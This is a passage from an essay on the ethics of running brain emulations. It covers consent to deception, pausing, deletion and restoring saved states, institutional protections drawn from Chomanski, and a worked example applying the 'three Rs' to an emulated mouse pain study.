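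Using emulations to forecast behaviour makes some deception hard to avoid. A negotiator who knows that he is one of 900 simulated copies and that no real money is at stake will not bargain as he would in life. Psychologists sometimes deceive volunteers and explain afterwards, and a person could agree to something similar before being scanned. But if the run is about to end, explaining means telling the emulated person that he is a copy and that the operators are about to stop him. It may be kinder not to tell him, which is a good reason to get the original person's informed consent to withholding the explanation, and to keep such runs short.

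Isolation can also be a safety measure. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) say AI development should avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Confining a very capable emulated mind to its own world might help avoid the first, but if that mind is a person, this amounts to imprisoning someone who has done nothing wrong.

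Sandberg told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers might work far better than real ones, because an operator could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. This would not relieve loneliness, fear, grief or boredom. Removing pain could also endanger an emulation with a robot body, which might not notice that its hand was caught in a door.

### Damaged versions, pausing and deletion

Some emulations will be in distress because the scan missed something or the model is wrong. Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge, warns that if builders treat these emulations exactly like human patients, they could not switch one off in any condition where switching off a biological person would be forbidden. They could then end up with a large number of emulation "patients" who use up resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

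When an emulation shows distress that nobody understands, the best first response is to pause it. A paused emulation computes nothing, so on the functionalist view it feels nothing, and it can resume when someone has found the fault. Pausing can still do harm. An emulated woman who is paused for thirty years may wake to find that her husband has died, and if nobody ever restarts her, the pause is no better for her than death. Each pause should therefore have a review date and a named person responsible for the review.

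How bad it is to delete an emulation depends partly on what else survives. Kent discusses Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning that someone in the future has thoughts and memories that follow on from one's own. If that is right, deleting a copy that separated from a surviving one a minute ago loses little more than a minute of memories, but deleting one that separated ten years ago ends a life that nobody else is living. There is no obvious cutoff between these cases, so builders should set a limit in advance on how long a copy can run separately and still be deleted, and ask the person to agree to it. Someone who rejects Parfit's view may regard even the one-minute copy as a separate person with their own life to lose.

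Restoring an emulation from a saved state doesn't change the past, although Schwitzgebel and Garza, in a passage Chomanski quotes, describe it that way and list it among the godlike powers of someone who runs a simulated world. If an emulated man spends a week in terror because of a software fault and the operators restore him to the previous Sunday, he won't remember the week, but he still went through it. Restoring him may be the kindest thing to do afterwards, but it also removes the only witness, so the operators should have to keep a record that they can't alter.

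### Vulnerability and institutions

All of this assumes that the operators want to treat the emulation well, and Chomanski asks what happens if they don't. He uses Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from A, who is free to withhold it. An emulation needs electricity, memory and surroundings, and may be able to get them only from the owner of the computer. Small children are similarly vulnerable until they grow up, but an adult emulation might remain that dependent for its whole existence without ever having agreed to it.

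Chomanski examines whether creating someone in this position is wrong by imagining a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo turned into a child with good prospects. The child would have an implant that can change its moods and intelligence or kill it, and Balthasar would control the implant. Accepting would be permissible in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. Real people are somewhere in between, so the answer depends on what stops Balthasar and everyone else from abusing the power. Chomanski concludes that protecting emulations depends mainly on designing institutions, not on finding virtuous scientists.

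Chomanski is sceptical of the obvious institutions, such as licensing bodies and ethics boards, because imperfect people would run those too. Companies that wanted to make emulations could gain influence over the licensing bodies, and he finds little solid evidence that the ethics boards that review research on human subjects protect those subjects. He also doubts Sandberg's proposals for encryption and for giving emulated people legal ownership of their hardware, since somebody would have to enforce them.

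Chomanski suggests protecting emulations through competition. Those that can earn money could pay agencies to protect them, and switch agencies if the first did a poor job. They might also choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete for their taxes.

An emulation can't leave a computer by itself. Someone has to copy it out, and an abusive owner could refuse, pause it before it complained, or restore it to a state from before it had heard of the agencies. Competition could help only after some authority had established a right to leave and could enforce it, so Chomanski's doubts about enforcement also apply to his own proposal. They support having several independent inspectors more than relying on a market.

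Infants, damaged emulations and animals can't hire anyone to act on their behalf. For animals, Chomanski suggests letting other people sue for them and keep part of the damages. This would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse but also, he admits, a reason to want it to happen. Records that operators can't change could also provide the evidence these lawsuits would need.

### An emulated mouse in a pain study

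The "three Rs" of animal research could offer a practical way to address these concerns, and Bostrom suggests adapting them to some digital minds. They are replacement (using methods that don't involve animals), reduction (using fewer animals), and refinement (causing less suffering and improving the animals' lives).

Suppose a laboratory tests a drug for lasting pain after a nerve injury on emulations made from the scanned brains of several mice. The emulations have to include the receptors the drug acts on and react to injury as mice do. Meeting these requirements also makes them likely to suffer, if any emulation can.

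Before the run, the researchers ask whether they need a whole brain. To find out whether the drug stops an injured nerve from sending signals, they can simulate the nerve and a piece of spinal cord. They need the brain only to find out whether the mouse seems to feel better, for example whether it sleeps normally and uses the injured paw.

If they do need it, they can reduce the number of runs by testing each mouse with and without the drug from the same saved state. In live mice, a first injury and treatment would affect the second, but a restored emulation starts afresh both times. Let B be the variance between mice and W the variance between runs of the same mouse. With n different mice in each group, the variance of the measured effect is

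2(B + W) / n

and if the same n mice go through both versions, it is

2W / n

provided that the drug works about equally well in all of them. If B is three times W, the second method needs a quarter as many runs for the same precision, or 20 instead of 80. With half an hour of pain in each, that is 10 hours in total instead of 40. The researchers still need scans of several mice, because otherwise they would only learn how the drug affects one.

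They then take the plan to a committee that includes someone from outside the laboratory. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, suggests that an experiment too painful for a biological animal may be too painful for an emulated one, so the committee should apply the same limit on pain to both. Existing animal law may not require any of this. Bostrom explains that Britain requires the project, the establishment and each researcher to have a licence for experiments on living vertebrates, but an emulated mouse is not obviously living. Extending the American Animal Welfare Act to emulations on its present terms might not help either, because it excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, as Chomanski points out.

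During the run, an emulated mouse's virtual cage should have nesting material, places to hide and things to explore. Mice are social, so the mouse may also need company, but every fully emulated companion is another animal to look after.

Virtual painkillers are of limited use in this study, because a mouse that receives no pain signals can't show whether the drug relieves pain. The researchers can still block the signals whenever they aren't taking measurements. But lasting pain may take weeks to develop, and the pain itself may cause some of the brain changes involved, so blocking the signals could alter the result. A few unblocked runs would show whether it does. If so, the committee has to decide whether the study is worth weeks of pain.

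The program should stop a run automatically when signs of distress pass a limit set in advance, because a human observer is too slow. If the emulation runs at 100 times normal speed and a technician takes 30 seconds to react, an emulated mouse spends another 50 minutes in pain.

After the run, the researchers first block the pain signals in all the mice, including those that never received the drug. They keep and share the recordings so that other laboratories don't have to repeat the injury. They can also keep the saved states from before the injury for later studies. Once they have checked the recordings, they should delete the saved states of mice in pain, because opening one to inspect it would start the pain again.
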